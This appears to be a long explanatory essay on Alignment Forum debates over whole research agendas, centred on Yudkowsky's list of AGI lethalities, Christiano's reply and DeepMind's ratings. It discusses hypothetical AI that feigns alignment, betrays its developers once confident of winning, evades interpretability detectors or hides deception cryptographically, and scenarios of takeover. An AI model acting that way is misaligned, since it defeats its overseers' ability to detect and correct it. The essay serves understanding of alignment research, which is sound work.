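# Public disputes over whole alignment research programmes on the Alignment Forum, and whether they changed anyone's research

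## What these disputes are and how to tell whether one changed research

The Alignment Forum is a website where researchers publish and argue about AI alignment, the problem of making very powerful AI systems act in line with human values. Since 2022 some of its longest arguments have been about whether an entire programme of research is worth anyone's time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal drew replies from Paul Christiano and from the alignment team at DeepMind. Four other disputes concerned:

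- shard theory, an account of how training gives an AI its values;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer;
- interpretability, the attempt to read what a neural network computes from its internal workings;
- AI control, research on keeping AI use safe even if the AI is deceiving its developers.

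The participants wrote a great deal. What they worked on afterwards, and why, is a separate matter and much harder to establish.

### The Forum and LessWrong

According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. A beta version appeared in July 2018, and the site launched under its present name that October. The LessWrong team built and runs it. LessWrong is larger and more open than the Forum. Yudkowsky founded it in 2009 for people who want to reason better, and AI has long been one of its main subjects. The two sites share a database, and every Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where people who cannot post on the Forum can join the discussion.

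Few people can post directly on the Alignment Forum. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a question-and-answer page from 2021, the administrators put the membership at about 50 to 100. Members can post and comment without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Several existing members have to be excited about a person's work before that person can join, even if they work on alignment for a living. Replying to a complaint titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator explained that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to send out invitations. Outsiders have had an easier route since August 2021, when the Forum began letting them submit posts for review. According to the *AF Non Member Submission Success* notice, the decision takes up to three days, and in the meantime anyone can read the post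 and comment on it at LessWrong.

The Alignment Forum's members in 2021 were researchers at places like DeepMind, OpenAI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, plus their collaborators. Somebody who attacks an agenda there may therefore be attacking the work of a former co-author or a possible funder, and much of the argument can continue in private.

### Karma, curation and the annual review

Readers vote on posts and comments, and the total is called karma. Moderators ask people to upvote whatever they want to see more of. Votes from established users count for more. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* lists an ordinary vote as worth one point from a new account and two from a user with 1,000 karma. In 2022 the team added a separate vote for agreement, which lets a reader reward a good argument and still mark it as wrong, but it applied only to comments. Readers may therefore upvote a post attacking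 an agenda because it convinced them or because they are glad the argument was made publicly, and the post's karma doesn't show which.

Moderators also curate about three posts a week, marking them with a star and emailing them to subscribers (over 30,000 in January 2025). Nearly all of those readers will never comment, so the thread won't show whether a curated post changed their plans.

The closest thing to a formal check is the annual review, which LessWrong describes on its wiki as something like the site's peer review. Each winter, users reassess posts that are one to two years old, a deliberate delay that lets the first excitement wear off. They cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and posts with two positive votes advance to a month of written reviews. Posts with at least one review then enter a final two-week vote.

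The voting rules limit how many posts one person can rate as important. In *Are we full of bullshit?*, the LessWrong team's call for reviews of posts from 2024, each person has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9, the maximum, uses 45, which fits the formula n(n + 1)/2 for a vote of strength n. Each person can therefore cast eleven votes at the top strength, and the software scales down the ballot of anyone who exceeds 500 points.

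The LessWrong review's verdict on a year of alignment writing comes from a few hundred voters. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team counted 5,330 posts from 2022 in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), of which 579 were nominated and 168 reached the final vote. There were 333 voters, and the 121 with at least 1,000 karma cast more than half of the votes. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) listed 363 voters and only 94 people who wrote reviews giving reasons for the verdict.

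Those written reasons are more useful than the ranking. The ranking can't settle an argument, since voters on the 2022 posts put Yudkowsky's list first and Christiano's reply to it third. Reviewers are explicitly encouraged to describe how a post affected them, including which of their plans it changed, and this is very nearly the evidence needed to tell whether a dispute changed research.

The review process has a bias against criticism, though. A commenter under the call for reviews pointed out that the first review of a bad post puts it into the final vote, so a critic does better to keep quiet. Another commenter objected that the process is a search for good posts, with no attempt to falsify popular ones. The replies were that anyone can compare a post's karma with its review result, and that a critical review with ten or more karma appears next to the post whenever the site features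 it. John Wentworth's criticism of a leading post on AI control was displayed this way.

### Disputing an agenda and disputing a result

A research agenda is a programme of work built on one view of what makes AI dangerous and what would help. An agenda-level exchange is a public critique of a whole agenda and the replies to it.

A dispute over a whole research programme is harder to settle by experiment than a dispute over a single result. In 2022, researchers identified the parts of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bag to" with the word "Mary". Somebody who doubts the result can reword the sentence or switch those parts off, and settle the dispute by seeing whether the model still finds the right name. But a critic of interpretability as an agenda could accept the whole study and still object that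 nobody has shown the method will work on a model big enough to be dangerous, or give an answer in time to act on it. Further experiments on GPT-2 small would not answer that objection.

People in the field know they have this problem. The Forum's administrators described the difficulty of alignment as unknown, "or at least unagreed upon". The person who called for reviews conceded that even where machine learning experiments are easy to repeat, it isn't clear how much they bear on whether and how AI will kill everyone. *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out...*, a post from January 2023, reported that many researchers wanted more reviewing. Its author had hesitated to set up anything official because a field without an agreed basic framework has trouble agreeing on what good work looks like.

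Without a decisive experiment, a debater can look for the other side's crux, a belief that would change their conclusion if it changed. Cruxes are easiest to find between people who already agree on a lot. Many alignment researchers work in camps, groups that share premises about the risk and mostly build on each other's work. Two camps can differ on a crux that can't be tested until much more powerful AI arrives, and by then the answer may not help either camp.

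### The main parties

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were deeply pessimistic about nearly everyone's plans. Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), thought the danger was real but much of Yudkowsky's confidence was misplaced. The alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, included Rohin Shah. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope were the main proponents of shard theory. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, developed and defended the AI control agenda. Wentworth, a frequent Forum author with his own research agenda, became its best-known critic.

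### Four outcomes

It is easy to say that a debate "had an impact" and mean almost anything by it. At least four different things can happen.

A dispute can lead a debater to change a stated belief, for example by revising a probability or withdrawing a claim. Identifying this change requires comparing what the debater said before and after. The change may be real without affecting research, because a researcher can concede several of an opponent's points and continue the same project if it never rested on them.

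A dispute counts as having changed research only if a debater or team changed the work itself after the exchange, and someone who took part in that decision gives the exchange as one of the reasons.

A dispute can change what onlookers choose to work on. This could well be the largest effect, since a student picking a first project has far less to lose than the founder of an agenda, but it is also the worst documented. One reviewer guessed, perhaps correctly, that most of the people who entered alignment over one year did so mainly because of a single post from 2022, but based this only on occasional conversations with newcomers.

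The camps keep their positions, but their replies get shorter and then stop, and each camp goes back to citing itself. Silence is hard to interpret, because people also stop replying when they have nothing more to say or have a deadline coming up.

One exchange can have several of these outcomes at once. A programme's founder may not change course, for example, while a few readers move to other work. It makes more sense to ask whether each person's research changed than to judge the thread as a whole.

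### Rival explanations

Researchers also change direction for reasons unrelated to forum posts. Four of these are common enough that one has to rule them out before giving an exchange any credit for the change.

New experimental results are the most respectable reason, other than a dispute, for researchers to change direction. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability some months after its work on causal scrubbing, a method for testing whether an explanation of a network's behaviour is right. A member of the team later wrote that the main contribution of that work had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability. By this account, it would be wrong to credit the change to anyone who was arguing against interpretability on the Forum at the time.

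More capable models are a bigger worry when judging whether a dispute changed research, because they affect everyone at the same time. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a widely read post, appeared in December 2022. A reviewer recalled a large shift in strategy around then, including their own, towards trying to slow AI down. Their best guess was that the post had been very influential, but they admitted that this was hard to tell. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three weeks before the post, which could also explain the shift.

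Researchers may also change agendas because their funding changes. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, grants for alignment work from its founders' charity ended. Someone who changed agendas that winter may have done so because an argument convinced them or because they needed a salary.

A change of employer is the hardest of the four to separate from the influence of a dispute. A new job brings new colleagues and someone else's priorities, and at a large laboratory it also brings access to models that outsiders can't study. All of this can redirect a person's research without any debate. But people also choose jobs that suit their beliefs, so the dispute may have led to the move.

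Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that an exchange changed someone's research. The evidence is good when the researcher cites a particular argument from the exchange, and when the results, models, funding or job they had at the time would not have led them to the new work anyway. If they cite the exchange but one of those other factors explains the change equally well, we can conclude little more than that the exchange may have contributed.

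### Why self-reports, and how they mislead

Nearly all the evidence about motives comes from researchers' own accounts, given a year or two later in comments, retrospectives and the annual review. Laboratories don't publish records of the meetings in which they drop a project. Pingbacks, the links between posts on the same site, show that people noticed a post, but an author may link to a post only to disagree with it.

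They may not know those reasons. One reviewer of a 2022 post noticed having followed its advice ever since reading it, but could not say whether the post had influenced them without their noticing or they had arrived at the same ideas independently. Such candour is unusual. Most people will give a reason when asked why they changed their minds, and a memorable public argument comes easily to mind.

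People also have motives to slant their accounts of whether a dispute changed their research. Announcing that a critic changed your mind earns respect on a site devoted to reasoning well, so small concessions may be over-reported. Large ones may be under-reported, since a team that has hired people and raised money for an agenda has little reason to announce that it dropped the agenda because of a blog post. Authors also often review their own posts, and they are not the best judges of how many readers they persuaded.

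The worst gap is the research and feedback that never reach the site. In the comments under the 2023 post on alignment reviewing, someone guessed that established researchers were more optimistic about some clusters of research than others. One researcher agreed, but said that the work was usually in papers and that the authors got the feedback privately. Reviewing it publicly, the researcher said, would take perhaps ten times the effort, because the review would have to make sense to strangers and meet a higher standard. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* explains that the LessWrong team has since let users nominate outside work, including papers, for the annual review. This helps cover the papers but not the private feedback, which probably includes some of the arguments that did change a project.

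## Yudkowsky's List of Lethalities and Christiano's reply

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), posted on 5 June, gives more than forty numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, will kill everyone. Christiano (2022) replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. LessWrong users have given the two posts almost the same karma, 929 points for the list and 898 for the reply, though the list has about three times as many comments.

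Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought AI might well take over the world, and that most research meant to prevent this was missing the hard parts. They disagreed about how much researchers could learn beforehand and how much AI could help them. Christiano also doubted that Yudkowsky knew enough to dismiss other people's research.

### What is on the list

In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky apologises for its poor organisation. He had tried several times to write a well-organised version, then gave up and published a set of "individual rants". MIRI later published a revised edition that cites the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and keeps the original numbering of the first 36 arguments.

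Yudkowsky calls each numbered argument a "lethality". Lethalities 1 to 9 are about strategy. In them he argues that somebody will build dangerous AI and that a weak, safe AI won't prevent it. Lethalities 10 to 36 are technical and cover the jump from safe training to dangerous use, the difficulty of giving an AI a chosen goal, the limits of reading its internal workings, and a few safety schemes such as setting several AIs to watch each other. The rest are about the alignment field, which Yudkowsky thinks is making no real progress and wouldn't recognise progress if it happened.

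Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. In MIRI's edition he says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible in principle. He says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that work. But he claims that nobody is on course to find those methods in time and get them right at the first critical attempt.

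### What Christiano conceded

Christiano conceded a lot to Yudkowsky. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that there may be no warning that people agree on beforehand. He expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, once AI has a large effect on it. He agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties because people drift towards whatever is tractable. He also agrees that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision.

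Christiano warns that he mostly states his disagreements without argument. For several, he gives only his judgement that Yudkowsky is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, and a sentence or two of reasons, so a reader who wants to know who is right has to go back to Yudkowsky's list and supply some of the argument.

Christiano's general complaint was that Yudkowsky raises good considerations and then asserts much more than they support. He argued that if twenty years of thinking about AI had given Yudkowsky unusually good intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict things better than people without them. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky thought would show this.

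### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI at a level where nobody could undo a failure of alignment. Yudkowsky says that practically all of the real danger comes from having to get this right. The argument, which starts in lethality 3 and continues in lethalities 13 and 14, goes roughly like this:

1. Above some level of intelligence, an unaligned AI kills everyone who might have learned from the mistake.
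2. Researchers can therefore experiment safely only on weaker systems.
3. Some problems appear only in stronger systems. An AI can't weigh up a real opportunity to kill its makers until it has one.
4. So the researchers' methods have to work, first time, on problems they have never met.

In Lethality 13, Yudkowsky roughly estimates how many problems might stay hidden. One of them is an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Lacking other information, he guesses that this problem is about the median in order of appearance. Around half of the others would then first appear after it, when the AI may already be hiding things.

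In disagreement 1, Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the idea that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then. He argues that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, interpretability standards they can't yet meet, and open theoretical questions. They lack pressure to solve alignment, however, because a company can build valuable AI without doing so. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

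The accusation doesn't fit the wording of lethality 3. In MIRI's edition Yudkowsky writes that "we can gather all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but he doubts that the information will carry over. He thinks researchers could try to provoke future problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the lethal ones, produce them, and find solutions that still hold in a much smarter system. So both men think experiments teach something, but they disagree about how much of it will still apply to smarter systems.

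In disagreement 16, Christiano argues that researchers can study deception in advance and that the problems hidden behind it don't add much to the overall risk. His reasoning is that if researchers fail to solve deception, they die anyway, and if they solve it, they can see the other problems and study those too. But this assumes that they can tell a real solution from one that works only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this in lethality 14, where he expects training against a toy version of the problem to produce local patches that break inside a superintelligence.

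One commenter took a position between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's. They argued that even a perfectly run programme of experiments might prevent only the really embarrassing failures, and that unforeseen ones could still occur once AI was dangerous. They saw the crux as how often that would happen and how long people would have to run dangerous AI before automated researchers solved alignment. Christiano did not estimate either in his reply.

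### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single large action, usually by a small group with a powerful AI, that stops others from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky thinks somebody will have to perform a pivotal act because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that about two years after the first group becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. He argues that if the leading companies all held back, they would only delay this, and that a weak, safe AI built by the most careful company would not stop the others.

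Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't recommend it, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power required. In lethality 7, he rules out anything much gentler. He argues that an act weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop the other groups, and that if people could stop them without dangerous AI, they could do it today. He concludes that the builders have to align an AI that is already strong enough to kill everyone.

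In disagreement 5, Christiano calls the idea of a "pivotal act" misguided. An aligned AI could advance alignment research, give doubters a convincing demonstration of the risk, and use up the "free energy", meaning the opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Each of these would reduce the danger without having to be decisive. He adds in disagreement 6 that a company strong enough to restrict the world's computers by force could also impose any other order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He accepts that winning such restrictions through ordinary political persuasion would be an unusual success, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is.

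In lethality 7, Yudkowsky finds no single weak act that would be enough, but this doesn't answer Christiano's proposal to use many partial measures together. The time limit in lethality 4 still applies, though, and the measures have to work against every later group, including those whose leaders despise talk of safety.

The best defence of Yudkowsky on this point came from a commenter, who gave three reasons why aligned AIs might leave the free energy unused. People might not trust their AI to guard nuclear weapons or to redesign itself. They might also be unwilling to break laws and cross borders, for instance by releasing defensive nanobots that harm wildlife, whereas an unaligned AI would have no such scruples. Finally, attack may be easier than defence. If an AI tries to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, its opponents have to prevent that, and an equally capable AI may not be enough.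 These reasons point to a gap in disagreement 5, which has only one clause about free energy.

Other commenters argued about whether people could rely on governments instead. One pointed out that early responses to COVID-19 ranged from highly incompetent to quite competent, so a bad response to AI isn't inevitable. Another replied that people already knew about pandemics and had cheap measures against them, such as masks, and that a virus doesn't fight back intelligently.

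### Checking an AI's work

Yudkowsky argues in lethality 30 that people couldn't check a pivotal act before allowing it, because the AI would be using facts about the world that they don't know and they couldn't work out everything its plan would do. In disagreement 19, Christiano says this is probably wrong and conflicts with practical experience of research and development, where checking a result is much easier than producing it. The dispute matters for plans to have AI do alignment research, since somebody would need to recognise good alignment research when the AI produces it.

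Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky means a sequence of actions whose consequences arrive afterwards. Christiano includes contributions to alignment research, which people can read, argue about and often test before relying on them. However, most experience of checking research comes from work by people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky also covers deception in Lethality 30, where he argues that you couldn't vouch for the plan of an unaligned person as clever as yourself who was trying to fool you. Christiano's short answer doesn't address deception.

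His own footnote also makes checking look harder. It lists ten difficulties discussed in ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows. In one, an AI tampers with its sensors in ways people couldn't recognise even if they examined its proposed actions for a very long time. In another, a bad action has no consequences that people can understand until many years later. Disagreement 19 makes more sense as a claim about typical research, and it isn't obvious how much alignment research is typical.

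### Useful AI before dangerous AI

Christiano expects AI to improve itself by doing the same research and engineering that people do, and to get better at it gradually, with no crucial point at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He thinks Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. In disagreement 4, he calls that expectation mostly unjustified.

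In disagreement 7, Christiano expects AI to help first in small ways, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, he thinks it can greatly speed up alignment research as well. He doesn't think this makes the problem go away, since it isn't clear why AIs would solve alignment if people can't. He concludes only that self-improvement doesn't by itself quickly create a lethal situation, because AI is speeding up both kinds of research.

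Self-improvement plays a small part in the numbered arguments of MIRI's edition, appearing in lethality 3 as one of several ways an AI could become dangerous. Yudkowsky's argument for fast gains, in lethality 15, relies mainly on human history. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and human behaviour stayed roughly in line with that even after farming began. Then people developed contraception and much other technology in one short burst.

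In Disagreement 4, Christiano is therefore responding to a view he attributes to Yudkowsky, and he partly admits this. He adds that if Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view, Yudkowsky's arguments about what humans have to solve appear to be wrong. This second argument is better, because if AI can contribute before the critical try, people don't have to solve every problem on the list without help.

A commenter who expected AGI to come from a technology other than language models wasn't reassured. This commenter thought language models would keep improving without becoming the dangerous kind of AI, which would plan using a learned model of the world and learn from rewards. That kind might go from attracting most of the field's attention to being able to destroy the world in only a couple of years, or in no time at all. Another commenter answered that Christiano would probably accept a couple of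 years, since the points on which he agrees with Yudkowsky allow for it.

Christiano put the chance of a "singularity", a runaway transformation of the world by AI, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. A commenter who expected it sooner told him that if he put the chance by 2030 at 50%, he should also expect faster progress at the end, less competent governments and fewer useful warnings. The long period of helpful AI in disagreement 7 seems to fit Christiano's dates much better than earlier ones.

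### Capabilities and alignment outside training

In lethality 21 Yudkowsky states what he calls the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." To generalise is to keep working in situations unlike those in training. With lethality 22, the steps are:

1. Questions about how the world works have something like a single right answer. An AI with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects it.
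2. Training doesn't correct goals in this way, because many different goals lead to the same good behaviour on the training cases.
3. General intelligence has a fairly simple core that works almost everywhere, which is why humans could walk on the Moon. Alignment has no such core.
4. When an AI starts to act far outside its training, its skills will therefore still work and its alignment may not.

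His evidence is again human evolution. Natural selection pushed very strictly for passing on genes, and it produced people who mostly want other things.

Christiano accepts part of this argument. In agreement 16 he writes that an AI will learn a good model of its environment more robustly than it will learn to be nice, which is close to the first two steps. But he objects to the leap from low intelligence to high. In disagreement 9 he says that the foreseeable ways of building AI don't require one, since developers can keep training the system as it gets smarter.

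Christiano also thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training and prefers animal breeding, where the breeder decides what to select for. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely have turned out that way. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. He calls this conclusion tentative, and Shah was pretty uncertain what the breeding experiment would produce.

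One commenter found a serious weakness in Christiano's disagreement 9. The important shift is from cooperation to betrayal, and an AI would betray its developers only when it was confident of winning. They would therefore have no examples of real betrayal to train on beforehand, however gradually its intelligence increased. Christiano was answering what Yudkowsky had written, since lethality 12 is about a drastic shift between levels of intelligence. The commenter's version is harder to answer, and it returns to Yudkowsky's point that alignment has to work on the first critical try.

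### Judging a line of research

Disagreement 13 matters most for disputes over whole agendas. Saying that a line of research will fail means claiming that no version of it will work, including versions nobody has thought of yet. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky tends to show that a particular technique doesn't immediately solve a problem and then becomes pessimistic about all research on that technique. A critic should at least address the strongest existing version and ask whether the objection would be hard to overcome as people learn more. Christiano finds Yudkowsky suitably open-minded about the tricks a future AI might discover, but much less open-minded about what future researchers might discover.

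Christiano's example is the use of interpretability tools in training, which Yudkowsky objects to in lethality 27. He argues that training an AI against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are merely harder to detect. This objection applies to any imperfect detector, however it is implemented. It doesn't rule out using a detector only to monitor an AI, which Yudkowsky addresses separately in lethality 26. He says that knowing an AI is planning to kill everyone doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger AI that isn't planning to.

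Christiano's criticism is fair as a rule for critics, but supporters of a bad programme can also use it to deflect objections indefinitely by saying that a better version is coming. Yudkowsky already concedes, in his example of a textbook from the future, that some approach would work. He and Christiano still disagree about whether people will find it in time, and disagreement 13 doesn't help to estimate that.

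The claim about contributors, number 41 on Yudkowsky's list, is more personal. He says that his analysis is certain to contain mistakes, and that finding and fixing them takes the same ability as writing the list from scratch "without anybody else prompting you". Apparently nobody else had written one, he says, even though he had been busy with other things for about five years. He concludes that he was still the only person who could.

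In disagreement 27 of his reply, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky's list was mostly rhetoric or teaching, and that other researchers had no particular reason to write one. He thought ARC's ELK report described at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones on the list, and that about half of the report's difficulties were also on the list. A reader who had skimmed the report complained that they couldn't find a bulleted list of difficulties. Christiano answered that the report was organised around possible solutions and the problems with each.

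In a comment on the list, alignment researcher Evan Hubinger quoted earlier writing he thought covered many of the same points, then gave five more problems off the top of his head. One was that nobody can verify a model's safety without access to its training process, since a deceptive model might hide its deception cryptographically. Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn these into a post, but said he had been trying to list more central difficulties. Because Yudkowsky also decides which difficulties are central, the test in lethality 41 is much harder for anyone else to pass.

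Even without these examples, the argument has a weak step. People can have an idea and not publish it.

### "Why privately?!"

A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment commented that he had privately written out his disagreements with Yudkowsky when the list appeared. Eleven of them matched Christiano's, including those about the first critical try, pivotal acts and imitating human thought. Unlike both men, he thought alignment failures might become a commercial problem early on, since nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

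Yudkowsky replied "Why privately?!" and asked whether people had been afraid to disagree before Christiano did. The student answered that a proper post would have taken a lot of effort and that he had expected somebody more established to write a better one. He had also been angry and had worried that people would take him for a self-impressed newcomer. Other commenters told Yudkowsky more bluntly that when a community leader describes most people's work as noise, people stop proposing ideas. The public record therefore probably understates how many readers, especially newcomers, disagreed with the list.

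More established researchers had less trouble. Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky before, strongly endorsed many of Christiano's points. He wrote that if Yudkowsky understood consequentialism (roughly, choosing actions for their results) well enough to justify his confidence, he would not have found it so hard to explain. Ngo still considered the intuitions valuable, and suggested that people who found them compelling should spend less time defending them at a high level and more time working them out in detail, for example with toy models. Shah agreed with almost all of Christiano's post and listed his exceptions, some time before the DeepMind team rated each lethality.

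The most useful exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about imitation. Yudkowsky had written in lethality 32 that words expose only the surface of human thought, so training a powerful system entirely on human words was probably impossible. He made an exception for a system powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". Christiano replied in disagreement 20 that there was something like a 50–50 chance that imitation would be economically competitive when AI began to transform the world. When a commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had only meant that imitation wouldn't be safe, Yudkowsky agreed. He said imitation could certainly produce a powerful system, but in the limit it would be a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues its own aims and works out how to imitate people.

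Christiano replied that the question was when systems would change from pursuing aims only because they imitate people who do, to imitating people because their own aims make that useful. He thought existing language models were clearly still at the first stage. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them copy human problem-solving than by making the solution necessary for predicting some text. Each stronger model that still behaved this way would be weak evidence that the change comes later than Yudkowsky thought, and he invited Yudkowsky to make some predictions.

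Another commenter argued that the change should come before an AI could infer facts about human brains from its knowledge of the wider world, but couldn't turn this into a concrete milestone. Yudkowsky argued in a later post that GPT models are predictors rather than imitators. He reasoned that to give the next word a high probability, a model has to work out whatever produced the text, which can be harder than writing it.

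### What can be scored by late 2026

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's record is impossible to assess because his predictions only apply to some later point. Several of Christiano's own claims have the same problem. Nobody can yet tell who is right about pivotal acts, or whether an AI would stay aligned once it was much smarter than people.

Disagreement 7 is the closest to being settled. By October 2026 AI systems write code and carry out research tasks inside the companies that develop them, and humanity hasn't lost control of its future to AI. Christiano was right that useful AI would come before any such loss of control. This weakens Yudkowsky's case less than it might seem, because none of the 36 numbered arguments in MIRI's edition depends on weaker AI being useless. He denies that the help AI could safely give would be enough. Christiano also predicted that alignment research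 would speed up along with AI research, and AI writing more code doesn't show that it has.

Events so far also fit the gradual self-improvement that disagreement 4 predicts, but they could look much the same if there were a threshold that AI hadn't reached yet.

The 50–50 estimate about imitation is hard to score because a single outcome can't show that even odds were wrong. Developers now commonly train a model on human text and then reward it for completing tasks. This is one of the intermediate methods Christiano mentioned in disagreement 20, and it doesn't clearly support either man's view.

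Christiano said researchers could learn about deceptive behaviour before the critical try by deliberately producing and studying it, and they have done this in language models. Yudkowsky doubted that the lessons would hold in a much stronger system, and experiments on today's models can't settle whether they would.

Christiano notes in disagreement 12 that Yudkowsky once expected real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. This is Yudkowsky's clearest wrong prediction, since large companies build the leading systems. It counts against his judgement of how research works, but has little bearing on whether those systems can be aligned.

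### What people did differently afterwards

The clearest change of belief in the thread was small. In disagreement 22, Christiano had written that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it had superhuman understanding of much of the world. Shah thought this was a very high bar if taken literally. Christiano agreed that the claim was incorrect and marked it as retracted in the post. He still expected AI's contribution to be large, so he kept disagreement 7.

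Alex Turner came away from Yudkowsky's post thinking alignment was easier, which Yudkowsky can't have intended. Turner changed his mind because he had expected the post to be pessimistic and found no new kind of obstacle in it. He answered lethality 19 with an early version of shard theory.

Yudkowsky's position barely changed. MIRI's revised edition keeps the arguments about the first critical try, pivotal acts and generalisation, without answering Christiano by name. It leaves out the claim that a real contributor could have written the list unprompted. The criticism may have contributed to the omission, or the claim may have seemed out of place in an edition for a wider audience.

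Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano wrote in the thread that the exchange would change his research. Christiano had little reason to change his. In disagreement 21 he says that most of his points aren't part of his central hopes or plans for alignment, and that his research already focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong.

There is slightly more evidence about onlookers. One reader told Yudkowsky that his harsher tone had led them to make different life decisions, but didn't say which. The moderator who curated Christiano's reply hoped that such public arguments would improve how the field uses its resources, but didn't report that they had.

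In the annual review, the list has three reviews, one of them by Ben Pace, and Christiano's reply has two. One person looking back on the reply still sometimes used it to correct people who thought a single "safety" camp was arguing with "optimists". A reviewer traced the disagreements to the speed of AI progress, attitudes to aligning AI built with current methods, and the rules of the debate. Both evidently found the reply useful for understanding the dispute. The reply may have influenced what some newcomers chose to work on, but that is a guess.

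One reviewer made a much larger claim, guessing that most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one post. The reviewer probably didn't mean the list or Christiano's reply, since Yudkowsky didn't publish the list until June. His April Fools' Day post about dying with dignity, which was already extremely pessimistic, fits the dates better. If the reviewer meant that post and guessed right, many of the newcomers had made up their minds before Christiano replied.

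## The DeepMind alignment team's ratings of each argument

About two months after Yudkowsky published his list, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind posted a reply, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), in which eight members of the alignment team rated all 43 of Yudkowsky's arguments. The team had been discussing the list to work out which arguments worried them most and what these meant for their own work.

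### How the ratings worked

Each person rated lethalities as "Agree", "Mostly agree", "Unclear", "Mostly disagree" or "Disagree", and could add a comment. The ratings were their own opinions, not those of DeepMind or its other safety researchers. In a comment on another post, Krakovna said DeepMind's two alignment teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff, so the eight raters were roughly a third of them.

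The post doesn't name the respondents, and it lists the ratings for each lethality in order from agreement to disagreement, so the first rating in one row and the first in the next may come from different people. This protects the respondents, but nobody outside the team can tell whether two or three people did most of the disagreeing or everyone disagreed with something.

The eight also worked from different texts. Some looked at Yudkowsky's original arguments and others at summaries of one or two sentences, though everyone had read the original at some point. The summary of lethality 5 is only "We can't just build a very weak system", so someone rating it may have judged a different claim from someone rating the full paragraph.

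### Agreement about the danger

The team agreed most with nine of the lethalities. They accepted that AI won't stop at human ability (1), that a sufficiently capable unaligned AI could easily take over (2), and that an AI's skills will spread to tasks nobody wanted it to be good at (8). They also accepted that some problems may first appear when AI is already dangerous (14), that training an AI on a goal doesn't reliably give it that goal (16), and that there is no dependable way to measure whether an output is aligned (18). The other three were that planning for results tends to conflict with accepting correction (23), that people can't foresee all of a powerful AI's options (28), and that human weaknesses make such an AI hard to contain (36).

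The team agreed with many of Yudkowsky's premises but was far from his conclusion that humanity is almost certainly going to die. Krakovna placed the team in the 10–50% range for the probability of doom. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, speaking only for herself, she put the chance that AI causes extinction in the next 15 years at around 10%.

The team disagreed most with four lethalities, and only one of these, lethality 24, is a technical argument about alignment. In it, Yudkowsky distinguishes between building a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own for humanity's good and building a corrigible one that lets people correct it. He thinks both are unworkable, for different reasons, and that people confuse the two. The team said they rarely saw this confusion. They were trying to build corrigible systems, and thought they might overcome the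 difficulties if they could avoid making an AI that pursues results by any means.

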